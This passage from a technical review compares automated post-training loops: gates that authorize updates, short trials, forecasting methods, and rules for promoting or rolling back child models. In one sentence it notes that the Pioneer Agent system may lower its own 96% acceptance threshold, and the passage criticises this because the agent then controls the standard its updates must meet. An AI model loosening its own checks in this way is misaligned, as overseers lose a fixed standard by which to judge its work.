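Correcting the labels therefore shifts the results for both rules together. BCIT authorized between 18% and 45% of the harmful updates (the paper reports 25%), and the additive rule authorized between 45% and 73% (the paper reports 62.5%). BCIT still authorized three fewer harmful updates than the additive rule, and *p* remains 0.25. The share of BCIT's authorized updates that were harmful becomes much less certain. The paper reports 14%, but the true figure could be as high as 36%.

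It is also unclear how well the audit represents a running loop. Four of its updates raised their target score by 10.9 to 14.2 points in a single step, whereas models in the same paper trained on only one of the three tasks for 36 GPU-hours gained 7.9 to 10.3 points. The audit probably used different parent models or tests from the full runs, and updates with such large effects may be easier to sort than ordinary ones.

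### Complete runs on equal budgets

The stronger evidence comes from complete runs, in which each decision affects the later parents. All runs started from Qwen3-4B and had 36 GPU-hours of compute. The records came from finance, SQL and function-calling datasets, and the loop applied them to a different benchmark in each of these areas. Li and colleagues ran each of the four main rules six times, with matched starting conditions and candidates. The score is the mean accuracy on the three target benchmarks.

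| Rule | Final score | BCIT's lead in pp (95% interval) | GPU-hours used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.5 | | 0 |
| Additive score | 44.4 | 2.63 (2.10 to 3.16) | 35.9 |
| Short trial for every candidate | 45.5 | 1.50 (0.85 to 2.14) | 35.8 |
| Additive score with veto | 46.1 | 0.90 (0.27 to 1.52) | 35.3 |
| BCIT | 47.0 | | 35.1 |

BCIT finished ahead of each alternative in all six pairs. If two rules were equally good, the same one would win all six pairs one time in 32 (*p* = 0.031), which is the lowest *p*-value this test can give with six pairs. BCIT also stayed within the retention limits, and its instruction-following scores were slightly higher than the starting model's.

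For now, BCIT's 2.63-point lead over the plain additive rule deserves more trust than its leads of 1.50 and 0.90 points over the other two rules. Li and colleagues added those two rules when they already knew BCIT's results, though they fixed the order of the comparisons before seeing the new scores. The model answers each of the 400 SQL test questions once, so every score should be a multiple of 0.25%. All the SQL scores for BCIT and the additive rule are, but 11 of the 12 for the two later rules aren't. One of them, 42.60%, would mean 170.4 correct answers. The paper's ablation runs, which remove parts of BCIT, have the same problem, and the reason is unclear.

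An earlier pilot with 24 GPU-hours found no benefit. BCIT, a version of BCIT without new proposals, and the additive rule all ended with the starting model, because none of the candidates they trained stayed promoted. A fixed schedule that trained on all three tasks at once kept a model whose mean score had fallen from 42.5 to 25.6. The pilot shows that a gate can't help if none of its candidates stay promoted. Li and colleagues changed the protocol before the 36-hour runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the later success depends on the new settings.

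All of this evidence comes from one four-billion-parameter model, three kinds of task and one retention benchmark. The same team wrote the compatibility fields and ran the tests. The audit suggests that the method depends on these fields more than on anything else, but no one has checked whether another team would fill them in the same way.

### What the gate saves

Wrongly authorizing training first wastes compute, because every trained child in these runs must still pass the same promotion rule. Over six runs, BCIT fully trained 62 children, of which 46 (74%) were promoted. The additive rule fully trained 63, of which 28 (44%) were promoted. BCIT therefore discarded 16 trained children, compared with 35 for the additive rule. The extra promotions can explain why BCIT's final models scored higher on nearly the same budget.

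These yields are far above those of most loops, partly because the records had already narrowed the candidates to plausible ones. *TREX* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that fine-tunes a 1.7-billion-parameter model on ten tasks. With Gemini 3 Pro planning the experiments, 38 of 200 attempted changes improved the score. With the smaller open model Qwen3-Next, 17 of 200 improved it, and 53 never ran successfully.

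A gate saves more training runs when few candidates are beneficial. Suppose 10 of 100 candidates are beneficial, the other 90 are harmful, and the rates from the audit hold. BCIT would authorize 9 beneficial and about 23 harmful updates, or 32 full training runs. The additive rule would authorize 8 beneficial and about 56 harmful updates, or 64 runs. BCIT would halve the number of runs, but most of them would still produce harmful updates.

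Poor authorization can also damage the final model, despite the promotion rule. Li and colleagues ran a version that used the same promotion rule as the others but trained every past success as long as the budget allowed. Averaged over three runs, its final model scored no better than the starting model, and its two instruction-following scores fell by 2.9 and 3.4 percentage points, exceeding the 2-point limit. Every promoted child had shown a gain on a separate set of questions, so some of those gains were probably noise or disappeared during later training. Any bad child that reaches the promotion rule may be promoted by mistake, and the gate reduces the number that reach it.

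On the audit's 24 candidates, short trials would have screened updates about as well as the records did. Authorizing every update that did not fail a short trial would have let through all ten beneficial updates, two harmful ones and three neutral ones. BCIT, using the records, authorized one fewer beneficial update and the same numbers of harmful and neutral ones. In the full runs, however, giving every candidate a trial used 0.74 GPU-hours more than BCIT and ended 1.50 points lower. The records may therefore be most useful for deciding which trials to skip, leaving more of the budget for full training.

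Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) also find, in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, that experience mainly saves time. They gave five agents sequences of related machine-learning tasks, most with a 30-minute limit. Each agent worked once with its files and history from earlier tasks, and once from a clean start. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the agents with experience led by an average of 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. By the end their lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead. Experience helped them reach a working solution sooner or start with a better one, but it didn't make them better at improving it afterwards. These tasks involved small predictive models, whose experiments are quick. Experience may matter more in post-training, where a loop without it may have time for only a few full runs and can't catch up by trying many alternatives.

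### Learning a ranking from past runs

BCIT relies on people to define when a past result applies. *Automatic Configuration of LLM Post-Training Pipelines* (Chwa, Wu and Lu, 2026) presents AutoPipe, which learns this from data. It covers pipelines that use supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. A configuration consists of a base model and settings such as learning rates and batch sizes.

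AutoPipe trains a ranking model on earlier runs. It compares two configurations only if they were used on the same dataset, because scores on different datasets are not comparable. The ranking model also receives features of the dataset, so it can prefer one configuration for one dataset and another for the next. For a new dataset, AutoPipe starts from this ranking and corrects it with partial training runs:

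$$\text{predicted score} = \text{score from past runs} + \text{correction from the partial run}$$

If the partial run is uninformative, the correction stays small and the prediction stays close to the ranking. Chwa and her co-authors tested the method on medical question answering. They left out each of ten datasets in turn, then tried an eleventh whose questions came from a source none of the others used.

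| How the configuration was chosen | Average over ten datasets | Dataset from a new source |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.362 | 0.452 |
| Best configuration from past runs | 0.529 | 0.181 |
| Ranking adjusted to the dataset | 0.557 | 0.592 |
| AutoPipe, with partial runs | 0.594 | 0.624 |

On the new source, the configuration with the best past record did much worse than a random choice. This is the clearest example of why a loop should not simply copy its most successful recipe, although it covers only one configuration on one dataset. AutoPipe's result took 1.1 GPU-hours. The best method that used complete training runs scored 0.622 and took 9.7 GPU-hours.

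A learned ranking needs many comparable past runs, which a new loop doesn't have. Chwa and colleagues don't include the resources needed to collect those runs in their figures. The ranking adapts to new data, whereas BCIT is meant to handle a parent that earlier promotions have changed. A builder could try a learned ranking that uses features of the parent's training history, but would first need records from many different parents.

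### Matching a past fix to a measured problem

A loop can also reuse an earlier fix when it detects the same problem again. *EvoTrainer* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop for reinforcement learning that records the history of model versions, recurring failures, tools that have worked, and findings from outside searches. People approve each training run and confirm each promotion.

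EvoTrainer's best example of reuse is a filter that removes groups of answers with equal or nearly equal rewards, which teach the model little or nothing in GRPO. The loop built the filter while training a model to repair software. It later found the same problem in competitive programming, where about 31% of groups had almost no variation in reward. Applying the filter raised the programming score from 49.04% to 50.21%. In mathematics, the filter also reduced the share of uninformative groups, from about 21% to 13%, but the score rose by only 0.96 points. Most of the remaining errors involved long calculations, so the loop next gave the model a code interpreter.

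The share of uninformative groups is a more direct test of whether the filter applies than a field marked "same task family". This test works across different kinds of task because the filter depends only on the rewards. But the mathematics result shows that a fix can remove the problem it targets without raising the score much. Each version had only one training seed, so gains of about a point could be partly luck.

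EvoTrainer's records also include well-documented failures. To discourage long attempts at software repair, the loop once multiplied the reward by a factor that fell as the model took more steps. The average attempt shrank from about 37 steps to one, and the success rate fell from 21.3% to zero. The same collapse occurred when the loop combined the factor with a different reward for correctness, but not in a branch that used that second reward without the factor. Evidence like this justifies a much broader warning than a single bad score would.

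### Using records to guide the next proposal

TREX uses its records to decide where to search next, and has no rule for rejecting a proposal. It arranges past experiments in a tree, in which each new experiment modifies an earlier one. To choose which experiment to build on, the loop gives each one a score:

$$\text{priority} = \frac{Q_v}{N_v} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N_v}}$$

In this formula, *Q*ᵥ is the total reward from experiment *v* and its descendants, *N*ᵥ is the number of visits to *v*, *N*_parent is the number of visits to the experiment it came from, and *c* sets the weight given to exploration. Suppose *c* is 0.2 and the parent experiment has had ten visits. A branch with an average reward of 0.60 after six visits gets a priority of 0.72. A branch with an average reward of 0.50 after one visit gets 0.80, so the loop tries this less explored branch next. The planning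 agent then receives a summary of the path to the chosen experiment, the other attempts made from the same point, and the largest successes and failures elsewhere in the tree. This helps it avoid repeating an experiment, but only the agent judges whether an old result still applies.

Published research can also supply records. *TrainExplorer* draws its candidate methods from a library of more than 300 papers. On the smallest target model, removing this planning step lowered the overall score from 37.77 to 32.51. Under BCIT's rules, a result from a paper would receive grade C at best, which caps its source strength at 0.5. That is enough to justify a trial if the conditions match well, but not direct training.

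Some systems discount records by age, such as *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), which by default halves the weight of a stored lesson every 30 days. But age is a poor measure of how much a parent has changed. In a loop that promotes three children in a day, a lesson from yesterday would keep 98% of its weight even though it concerns a model three generations old. Discounting by the number of promotions instead of days would be slightly better, and checking what changed would be a larger improvement.

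### When an agent judges the evidence

*Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest parallel to BCIT. The system stores each past experiment with the conditions under which its finding applies and what it implies for later decisions. When there is a new idea to assess, a language model judges whether these records are sufficient. If so, it decides whether to pursue, revise or reject the idea. If not, it identifies the missing evidence and designs an experiment of at most two minutes to obtain it.

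On 25 machine-learning research topics, the full system scored 0.674 out of 1. The score fell to 0.565 without the short experiments and to 0.506 without the records, so neither could replace the other. Replacing the lessons with the raw records lowered the full system's score only to 0.649. A language model graded the code, its execution and the conclusions, so these scores measure the quality of the research, not how much a trained model improved. The system starts each topic with an empty library, so Wei and colleagues leave open whether records from one task would mislead it on another. BCIT's conditions and veto are meant to prevent that.

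Letting a model judge relevance is more flexible than using five fixed fields, but stored experience can mislead the model. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of research agents on long tasks, found that memory can preserve an earlier misjudgment or keep an agent on one approach when starting fresh would have worked better. Qin and colleagues tested whether relevance matters by giving agents summaries of earlier experiments, either from related forecasting tasks or from an unrelated series of tasks. For three of the four agents with reported results, the related summaries improved the first solution by 2.6 to 5.9 points but slowed the search that followed. The effect on final scores was small for three agents and negative for the fourth.

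A builder can run the same check on a post-training loop by swapping records between updates before the gate makes its decisions. If the decisions are about as accurate with the wrong records as with the right ones, the loop gains nothing from the records' content.

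## Running a short trial on the current model

When it is unclear from the records whether a candidate update is worthwhile, the loop can run a short trial. The loop applies the update to the current parent using a small part of the full budget, then uses the result to decide whether to give the candidate the rest. Unlike records from earlier parents, the trial tests the update on the model it would change, but it covers only the beginning of training.

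### How a trial runs

In BCIT, the loop copies the current parent and trains the copy for about a fifth of the full budget. It then scores the copy and the untouched parent on the same questions with the same evaluator. Li and colleagues keep these questions separate from the ones the promotion rule uses later, so a lucky trial score can't also help the child to be promoted. The trial model itself can never become the parent. Limits fixed in advance sort the results into three outcomes:

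| Outcome | Condition | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The target gain reaches the trial's threshold, every retention limit holds, and nothing fails to run or parse | Full training |
| Fail | The target falls too far, a retention limit breaks, or the run fails | Rejection, for this parent only |
| Inconclusive | Anything else | Full training if a preset rule reserved budget for it and enough remains; otherwise the parent stays |

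A trial can be the first part of the full run. If it passes, training continues from where it stopped, and no compute is lost. The trial can also be a separate short run, in which case full training starts again from the parent model and the loop uses compute on both.

Continuing the trial into the full run takes less compute, but it means scoring the model while the learning rate (the size of each training step) is still high. In Li and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning, the learning rate rises briefly and then falls along a cosine curve. A fifth of the way through, it is still above 90% of its peak, and scores can shift as it falls. A separate short run can complete its own schedule, so its model is more settled, though trained on less data.

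### How often short and full runs agreed

To measure how well trials predict full runs, Li and colleagues gave all 24 candidates from their audit a short trial as well as the full run, and compared three trial budgets:

| Planned budget | Median actual cost | Same direction as full run | Rank correlation | Pass / fail / inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 15 of 24 (62.5%) | 0.42 | 9 / 7 / 8 |
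| 10% | 11% | 18 of 24 (75.0%) | 0.61 | 10 / 8 / 6 |
| 20% | 17% | 20 of 24 (83.3%) | 0.72 | 10 / 9 / 5 |

Thirteen of the full runs raised the target score, so always predicting an increase would have been right 13 times. The 5% trial was right only slightly more often. Even for the 20% trial, the 95% interval for agreement runs from 63% to 95%.

Of the ten candidates that passed the 20% trial, eight were beneficial and two harmful, a precision of 80%. Failing was a more reliable signal, because all nine candidates that failed also lowered the target in the full run. All five inconclusive candidates raised the target, by 3.0 to 14.2 percentage points. Two of these are labeled beneficial, and the other three are among the updates mislabeled as neutral.

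In four cases, the trial and the full run moved in opposite directions:

| Candidate | Method | Trial | Full run | Trial outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S04 | supervised fine-tuning | +15.3 pp | −3.0 pp | pass |
| G04 | reinforcement learning | +9.4 pp | −2.3 pp | pass |
| S07 | supervised fine-tuning | −1.8 pp | +3.0 pp | inconclusive |
| G10 | reinforcement learning | −3.6 pp | +8.1 pp | inconclusive |

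A stricter threshold would not have solved the problem. S04 had the fifth-largest trial gain of the 24 candidates, and a threshold high enough to exclude it would also have excluded five of the eight beneficial candidates that passed. The inconclusive category did help, because rejecting every candidate whose score fell in the trial would have discarded S07 and G10.

### Why early training can mislead

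Li and colleagues do not explain the reversals, but their results suggest that early training may disrupt the model in ways that later training partly undoes. The target score moved by an average of 12.1 points, up or down, in the trials and by only 6.2 points in the full runs. The trial effect was larger for 18 of the 24 candidates. The two scores probably also come from different questions, which could explain some of the gap. In either case, the size of a trial gain is a poor estimate of the final gain.

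Some effects also appear late. In GRPO, problems that the model always gets wrong provide no training signal, so an update can look useless until the model starts to solve some of them. Damage can also appear late, as with the misalignment that Schreiber and Goldstein studied, so a trial that stops at 20% could miss it even with a good safety test.

Machine learning researchers have long judged training runs by their early results and struggled to choose when to stop. Hyperband, published by Lisha Li, Kevin Jamieson and colleagues in 2018, is a well-known method for choosing training settings. One of its schedules might train 27 configurations for one unit of time, the best nine for three units, the best three for nine, and the best one for 27. This works only if the early ranking resembles the final one. Since nobody knows in advance how early is too early, Hyperband also runs schedules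 that start with fewer configurations and train them for longer. It compares configurations with one another, but a loop has to compare each candidate with its parent, because even the best of several candidates may be harmful.

### When a trial pays for itself

Each trial uses 17% of the compute of a full run, so testing the same 24 candidates uses the equivalent of 4.08 full runs. Training the ten that pass brings the total to 14.08 runs and yields eight beneficial children, or 1.76 runs per beneficial child. Training all 24 without trials yields ten beneficial children, at 2.40 runs each.

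The answer depends on the share of candidates that are beneficial, *p*. Let *c* be the cost of a trial as a fraction of a full run, *r* the share of beneficial candidates that pass, and *f* the share of other candidates that pass. If full training starts again after the trial:

$$\text{full runs per beneficial child} = \frac{c + rp + f(1-p)}{rp}$$

Without trials the figure is 1/*p*. Li and colleagues' results give *c* = 0.17, *r* = 8/10 and *f* = 2/14. If these rates hold for other sets of candidates, the costs are:

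| Beneficial candidates | Precision of a pass | No trial | Trial, then restart | Trial, then continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38% | 10.00 | 4.73 | 4.29 |
| 42% (the 24 candidates) | 80% | 2.40 | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| 74% | 94% | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.17 |
| 90% | 98% | 1.11 | 1.26 | 1.08 |

Running a trial on every candidate saves compute if fewer than about 74% of candidates are beneficial, or fewer than about 94% if the full run continues from the trial. The trial's 80% precision depends on how many of the candidates are beneficial. When only one in ten is, most candidates that pass the trial are not beneficial, but trials still halve the compute needed. Loops with a low yield, such as AutoTrainess, are close to this case.

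If the three inconclusive candidates with disputed labels are in fact beneficial, training everything would yield 13 beneficial children at 1.85 runs each, and training only the passes would take almost as many runs per beneficial child. Training the inconclusive candidates as well is safer. With restarts, it takes 1.91 runs per beneficial child under the paper's labels and 1.47 if those three are beneficial, which is fewer than training everything in both cases. On this small sample, a trial is most useful for rejecting the candidates that clearly fail.

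The cost table also suggests why testing every candidate ended 1.50 points behind BCIT in the complete runs. Well-supported candidates fall near the bottom of the table, where a trial adds little. Six trials also use about as many resources as one full run, and BCIT trained only about ten children per run. A version that instead rejected every candidate BCIT would have tested finished 1.76 points behind BCIT over three runs. Trials therefore seem most useful for candidates that the records neither support nor rule out.

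Trials should also become more valuable as a loop progresses. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) examined the logs of AutoSOTA, a system that repeatedly edits the code of published machine-learning projects. The share of edits that helped fell from 70% in the first two iterations to 43% from the sixth onward.

### Forecasting with little or no training

Several methods try to predict an update's effect with less compute. Two of them apply to changes in model weights. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) combines a very short training run with measurements of the dataset, and Liu and colleagues, who studied five model families, measure how a model responds to small standard updates. Ji and Ding's method compares proposed edits to training code. *Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) forecasts the effect of edits to an agent's own code when the weights of its language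 model stay fixed.

| Method | What changes | Inputs | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | model weights | 14 dataset measurements and 10 from a 100-step run | typical error of 1.47 pp on 370 unseen runs |
| Liu and colleagues | model weights | effects of four tiny standard updates | squared error 71% to 78% lower than a forecast from current scores, on two unseen families |
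| Ji and Ding | training code | two written proposals | correct on 79.5% of the pairs where it gives a verdict |
| Xie and colleagues | agent code | the edit, the current agent's results and past edits | error 9% to 24% lower than that of the initial forecaster |

Luo and colleagues trained their predictor on LoRA runs from one fixed model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to predict the model's final score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The inputs included dataset measurements, such as the share of duplicate examples, and training measurements from the first 100 steps, such as the stability of the loss. Extending the loss curve from the same 100 steps gave a typical error of 7.43 points, compared with about 3.5 points when the predictor used only the dataset measurements or only the training measurements.

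The inputs can also help diagnose a bad recipe. The method correctly predicted that one run would fail. In that run, the loss was unstable and the data contained many duplicates and outliers. Lowering the learning rate, adjusting the optimizer and cleaning the data raised the final score from 20.2% to 48.7%. A builder can record the same measurements during any trial with little overhead.

An error of 1.47 points is larger than the 1 percentage point gain that a loop may be looking for, though it is small relative to scores that range from about 20% to over 70%. Achieving that accuracy also took more than 1,300 runs. With 400 runs on Llama-3-8B, the error was 5.02 points. A loop changes its parent with every promotion and can't collect hundreds of runs for each new parent.

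As in the cost table, approvals are less reliable when successes are rare. When Luo and colleagues set the bar for success at 65%, about 19% of runs cleared it, and about 95% of the runs the method approved were successes. When the bar was 70%, only 2.9% of runs cleared it, and the share of approved runs that were successes fell to about 28%.

Liu and colleagues' method handles a changed parent more directly. It trains four copies of the parent for eight steps each on synthetic tasks, such as rewriting symbols or summarizing tables, and records how each copy's scores change. A predictor fitted on other model families then uses these changes to predict the effect of a real candidate. The researchers fixed all their predictions for the GLM and Granite families before training the candidates.

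The forecasts were better at estimating the size of effects than their direction. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the version chosen to predict direction reached 0.75 on GLM but only 0.66 on Granite, where it did no better than a forecast from current scores. On GLM, it also predicted the wrong direction for every clear effect of the science update. The candidates were only eight steps long, so the four measurements took as much training as four candidates. The measurements would take little training compared with full updates, but the forecasts' advantage shrank as training grew longer. In a test on nine GLM versions, forecasts that also used current scores reduced the error by 45% for four-step updates and 25% for sixteen-step ones. Whether the method works for updates of thousands of steps is unknown.

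Ji and Ding's method needs no training. A language model reads two proposals for the same code and picks the one more likely to improve the result. It judges each pair twice, once in each order, and gives a verdict only if the answers agree. The 79.5% figure comes from 296 pairs in which one edit had helped and the other had not.

This judgment became unreliable as the loop progressed. On a larger set of 366 pairs, accuracy fell from 82.8% early on to 56.9% once the code contained at least three accepted changes, and the model gave verdicts more often. Later choices may be harder, but showing the model a few similar past edits, each marked with whether it had worked, raised late accuracy to 83.5%. Adding the recorded reasons for failures lowered it to 80.6%.

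The full method also improved live searches when the number of training runs was equal. On nanochat, a small language model trained from scratch, the method proposed several edits at each step and ran the most promising one. After 100 experiments, it had improved the validation score by 10.7%, compared with 7.1% for a loop that ran its first idea. A loop that proposed several edits but ran the first one improved the score by only 6.9%, so the benefit came from choosing among them. A post-training loop could use the same comparison to decide which candidates to try, although Ji and Ding did not test it on a parent whose weights change.

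Xie and colleagues use forecasts to improve proposed edits instead of rejecting them. Their forecaster predicts the result on each task, and if the predicted total is below the current agent's score, the agent gets one chance to revise its edit. The system then evaluates the edit regardless of the new forecast, so a wrong forecast can't block a good edit. On 166 unseen programming tasks, the resulting agents gained a median of 13.25 points over the initial agent, compared with 5.42 points without forecasts. A post-training loop could also revise a recipe after a poor forecast, before running a trial.

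All four methods predict the immediate result of an update, but that result may not last through the next update. Dutta and colleagues measured such losses in their *Third Eye* study. They also tried forecasting in earlier tests and found no validated advantage.

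## Deciding whether to promote or roll back

Once a candidate has finished full training, the loop can score the child model directly, then apply a promotion rule to determine whether it replaces the parent. Published rules differ in how much loss they allow on other skills, and in whether they use average scores or count the individual questions that the parent got right and the child gets wrong.

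### Five promotion rules

BCIT has the most explicit limits. Li and colleagues promote a child only if it raises its target by at least 0.5 percentage points, lowers neither of the other two target skills by more than 1 point, stays within the retention limits and runs without failure. A combined score must also be positive:

$$U = \frac{1}{3}\sum_r \frac{\Delta_r}{\kappa_r}$$

Here Δ_r is the change in score on finance, SQL or function calling, and κ_r is the smallest change that counts as meaningful, 1 point for each skill. Suppose a finance update raises the finance score by 0.6 points but lowers SQL by 0.5 and function calling by 0.4. It passes every separate limit, but the average, *U*, is −0.1, so the loop keeps the parent. The loop also rejects any child that breaks a separate limit, even if its average is positive.

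*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repairs small models already in use, starting from logged answers that a judge has marked right or wrong. To be accepted, the new model must get at least 96% of the failed cases right and break at most two answers in a sample of cases the old model got right. The same limit applies to the previous checkpoint's test set. The paper is inconsistent about whether a model that breaks exactly two answers passes.

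Atreja and colleagues limited breakages by count because a percentage limit would permit more of them on a larger test. But on a sample ten times as large, the same count allows only a tenth of the breakage rate. The agent may also lower the 96% requirement if it judges that training can't fix the remaining failures, which gives it some control over the standard its own updates must meet.

*CLAP* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes release control for business assistants at MatrixOrigin. CLAP has one gate before training and another after it. The first blocks a run if training and test data overlap, or if the source documents don't support the expected answers. For reinforcement learning, it also checks that the rewards separate good answers from bad ones. The second gate requires the child to be at least as good as the baseline, with factual errors, response time and other risks below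 set limits. CLAP then replays test cases through the whole application, including its document search. It can promote the child, release it to a small share of users (a canary release), hold it, reject it or roll back. The paper gives no values for the limits, so a builder can copy the sequence of checks but not the exact rule.

Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, specifies a release gate with four checks. A child must pass all four, and a check that nobody ran counts as failed:

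- **Improvement:** the child wins significantly more groups of related tasks than it loses against the parent, and solves at least as many tasks in total.
- **Retention:** accuracy falls by at most 5 points on the held-out tests of every earlier release.
- **General ability:** accuracy falls by at most 2 points on a fixed set of general tasks.
- **Serving:** the model running on the server agrees with the trained one on at least 75% of up to eight tasks.

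The serving check can catch a server that loads the wrong adapter. Schröder also points out weaknesses in the other checks. With only 40 general questions, losing one correct answer lowers the score by 2.5 points, which exceeds the 2-point limit. When a release teaches facts, its held-out tests contain facts that weren't in the training, so passing them doesn't show that the model kept what it learned.

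*Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) has the most permissive of the five rules. Its loop tracks a fixed target benchmark and a second, diagnostic score. When progress stalls, the loop changes the diagnostic score, for example by adding harder questions or a related task. It keeps new training data if either score improves, unless the target score falls by more than a small tolerance. If an update has no real effect and the two scores vary independently by chance, this rule accepts it between 50% and 75% of the time, depending on the tolerance.

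| System | What must improve | Permitted loss | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCIT | target, by 0.5 pp | 1 pp on each other target skill | positive combined score |
| Pioneer Agent | known failures, to 96% right | two newly broken answers | same limit on the previous test set |
| CLAP | nothing, but quality must not fall | configurable risk limits | replay in the application |
| Schröder's release gate | task groups won against the parent | 5 pp on earlier releases' tests, 2 pp on general tasks | served model matches trained model |
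| Sage-Evolve | either of two scores | small tolerance on the target | none on other skills |

Sage-Evolve averaged 73.7 across eight target benchmarks, compared with 66.4 for a loop given only the target score. This doesn't show that Sage-Evolve's promotion rule is sound, because the agents in the two loops also had different information. The paper also reports the best checkpoint from each run, so a bad addition late in a run wouldn't lower the reported score.

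### Answers that a child newly breaks

An accuracy score shows only the difference between the answers a child fixes and the ones it breaks:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{\text{fixed} - \text{newly broken}}{\text{number of questions}}$$

In one of Schröder's experiments, Qwen3-4B learned to predict what short Lua programs print. In each round, the model wrote programs, an interpreter ran them to get the correct output, and the loop trained the model mainly on those whose output it had predicted wrongly. The table compares a parent and its child on the same 889 questions.

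| | Child right | Child wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Parent right** | 94 | 28 | 122 |
| **Parent wrong** | 29 | 738 | 767 |
| **Total** | 123 | 766 | 889 |

Accuracy rose only from 13.7% to 13.8%, but the child model failed 23% of the questions its parent had answered correctly. The loop had promoted the child because it fixed 13 answers on the development questions and broke only 8. A builder can make the same table from both models' saved answers, without running extra tests. The comparison matters most for a model already in use, because people and software may rely on the answers that used to be right.

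A limit on newly broken answers also needs to allow for chance. In a later series, Schröder retrained four models on the same data with a different random seed. On 2,340 new questions, each retrained model wrongly answered 55 to 57 that its original had answered correctly, although average accuracy was almost unchanged. The originals had each answered about 390 correctly, so changing the seed alone broke roughly one in seven correct answers. Pioneer Agent's limit of two newly broken answers would have rejected all four retrained models.

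Few tasks are likely to be this unstable, since the model answered only about 17% of these questions correctly. Usama and Qadir found that broken and changed answers concentrate where a model has almost no preference between the options. Their medical and legal updates changed 50% to 60% of these near-ties, but at most 0.4% of the most confident answers. A builder can measure the effect of a new seed on the actual task, set the general limit above that level, and set a separate limit of zero for answers that must never break.

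The retraining experiment also affects what the loop should record after a promotion. One retrained model beat its original by 87 answers to 57, a significant difference when tested on individual questions (*p* = 0.008). A loop might be right to promote that model, but it should not record the gain as the recipe's doing, because both models had learned from the same data.

### What happened when the gates ran

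Pioneer Agent's best-documented rollback happened on CLINC150, a set of customer requests that a model sorts by intent. The deployed model had classified 2,546 of 2,999 requests correctly. The agent trained a new version on 1,254 examples, which got 450 of the 453 failed requests right (99.3%) but newly misclassified one of the 198 requests in the regression sample. The agent then added 17 examples aimed at two of the remaining errors. The score fell to 98.5%, and the agent returned to the earlier version.

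Atreja and colleagues report a rise from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the first figure covers all 2,999 requests and the second only the 453 that had failed. The training data also included corrected versions of failed requests, so the second figure partly measures how well the model learned its training examples. The fall to 98.5% is a difference of about four requests, and a different random seed could also have caused it. Rolling back was still sensible, because the second version showed no measured gain.

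The same paper compares Pioneer Agent with naive retraining, which trains on all incoming data and always deploys the result. The data arrived in three stages, with the share of harmful examples rising from 15% to 40%. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, Pioneer Agent finished at 76.1% and naive retraining at 33.1%. The abstract describes this 43-point gap as a decline, saying that naive retraining "degrades by up to 43 points", but naive retraining lost only 0.9 points on TriviaQA, from 34.0%. Its largest fall in accuracy was on school mathematics with Qwen3-8B, from 71.6% to 62.6% after the first stage, and it finished at 64.7%. On a set of science questions, it gained 2.9 points.

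Pioneer Agent also filters out harmful examples and can train twice per stage, so its lead over naive retraining doesn't measure the value of rollback alone. On the mathematics task, a rule that kept the first model would have finished at 71.6%, 6.9 points above naive retraining. Pioneer Agent reached 81.2%, so most of its lead there must have come from better training data and a better first model.

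CLAP's results show why a release decision needs more than one average. Supervised fine-tuning on five batches of manufacturing data raised the mean score by 1.0 point on a 100-point scale, but scores rose for only three of the batches. The separate changes were −1.0, −0.1, +0.8, +1.8 and +3.4 points. Each batch had only 100 test cases, so chance could explain several of these changes. A builder serving all five business areas would have reason to promote the models for some areas and hold the others.

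The results were worse with reinforcement learning. All five batches passed CLAP's checks before training, but during training the models' output probabilities moved extremely far from their starting values. CLAP held back all five models. Reward had risen in two of them, so a gate based only on reward would have promoted those two.

The application replay tested another fine-tuned model on 100 cases. With document search, it got all the main fields right in 78 cases, compared with 71 for the base model, but its slowest responses took 4.6 seconds, compared with the base model's 3.8. Without document search, neither model got a single value right. Since the fine-tuned model was trained specifically for use with document search, the replay doesn't show whether the five models from the first experiment would also help in the application.

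In Schröder's main experiments, a weaker gate than the four-part one promoted any child that fixed more development answers than it broke. In the most successful series, it promoted all twelve children. Average accuracy on a new exam went from 8.3% to 8.7% after the first round, which is indistinguishable from no change, and then to 13.8% and 16.7%. The weak gate did little visible damage, probably because each child started from the base model and trained on a growing set of examples with correct answers. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about using such a gate in a loop that keeps training the same weights.

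In a separate experiment on a 27-billion-parameter model, two promotions produced no measurable gain over the base model. The first child had seemed better because it was compared with an old exam score for the base model, from different server software that had cut some attempts short. When the base model was retested under the new conditions, the child no longer beat it. A loop should therefore score the parent and child together, under the same conditions, even if it already has a score for the parent.

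### Keeping the parent as an option

A loop that has to choose one of its new child models will deliver a worse model whenever all of them are worse than the parent, as ImproveAnyTask did on SuperGPQA.

Keeping the parent has to be an option at every promotion and again at the end of the run. Comparing the last child with the original model on held-out questions at the end can reveal small losses that the loop missed.

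Never updating is also a useful baseline for judging a gate. In *Third Eye*, Dutta and colleagues tested a conservative admission rule that did no better than never updating. A gate that rejects many harmful updates can look effective and still be worse than never updating if the updates it accepts do harm.

Keeping the parent model has drawbacks too. It would have left the CLINC150 model misclassifying 15% of requests. Rejecting an update also doesn't suggest what to change next. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* treats a long series of failed improvements as a reason to change the diagnostic tests, since the old ones may no longer reveal any weakness the loop can fix. The loop can change the tests while keeping its current model.

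### Certifying that an update stayed within its declared region

None of these rules limits changes on questions outside the test sets. A developer who has declared in advance which inputs an update should affect can also test whether it changed decisions on other inputs. Usama and Qadir do this by running the old and new models on the same unlabeled traffic. For each input outside the declared region, they record only whether the two models made different decisions, such as choosing different options on a multiple-choice question, so they don't need to know the right answer.

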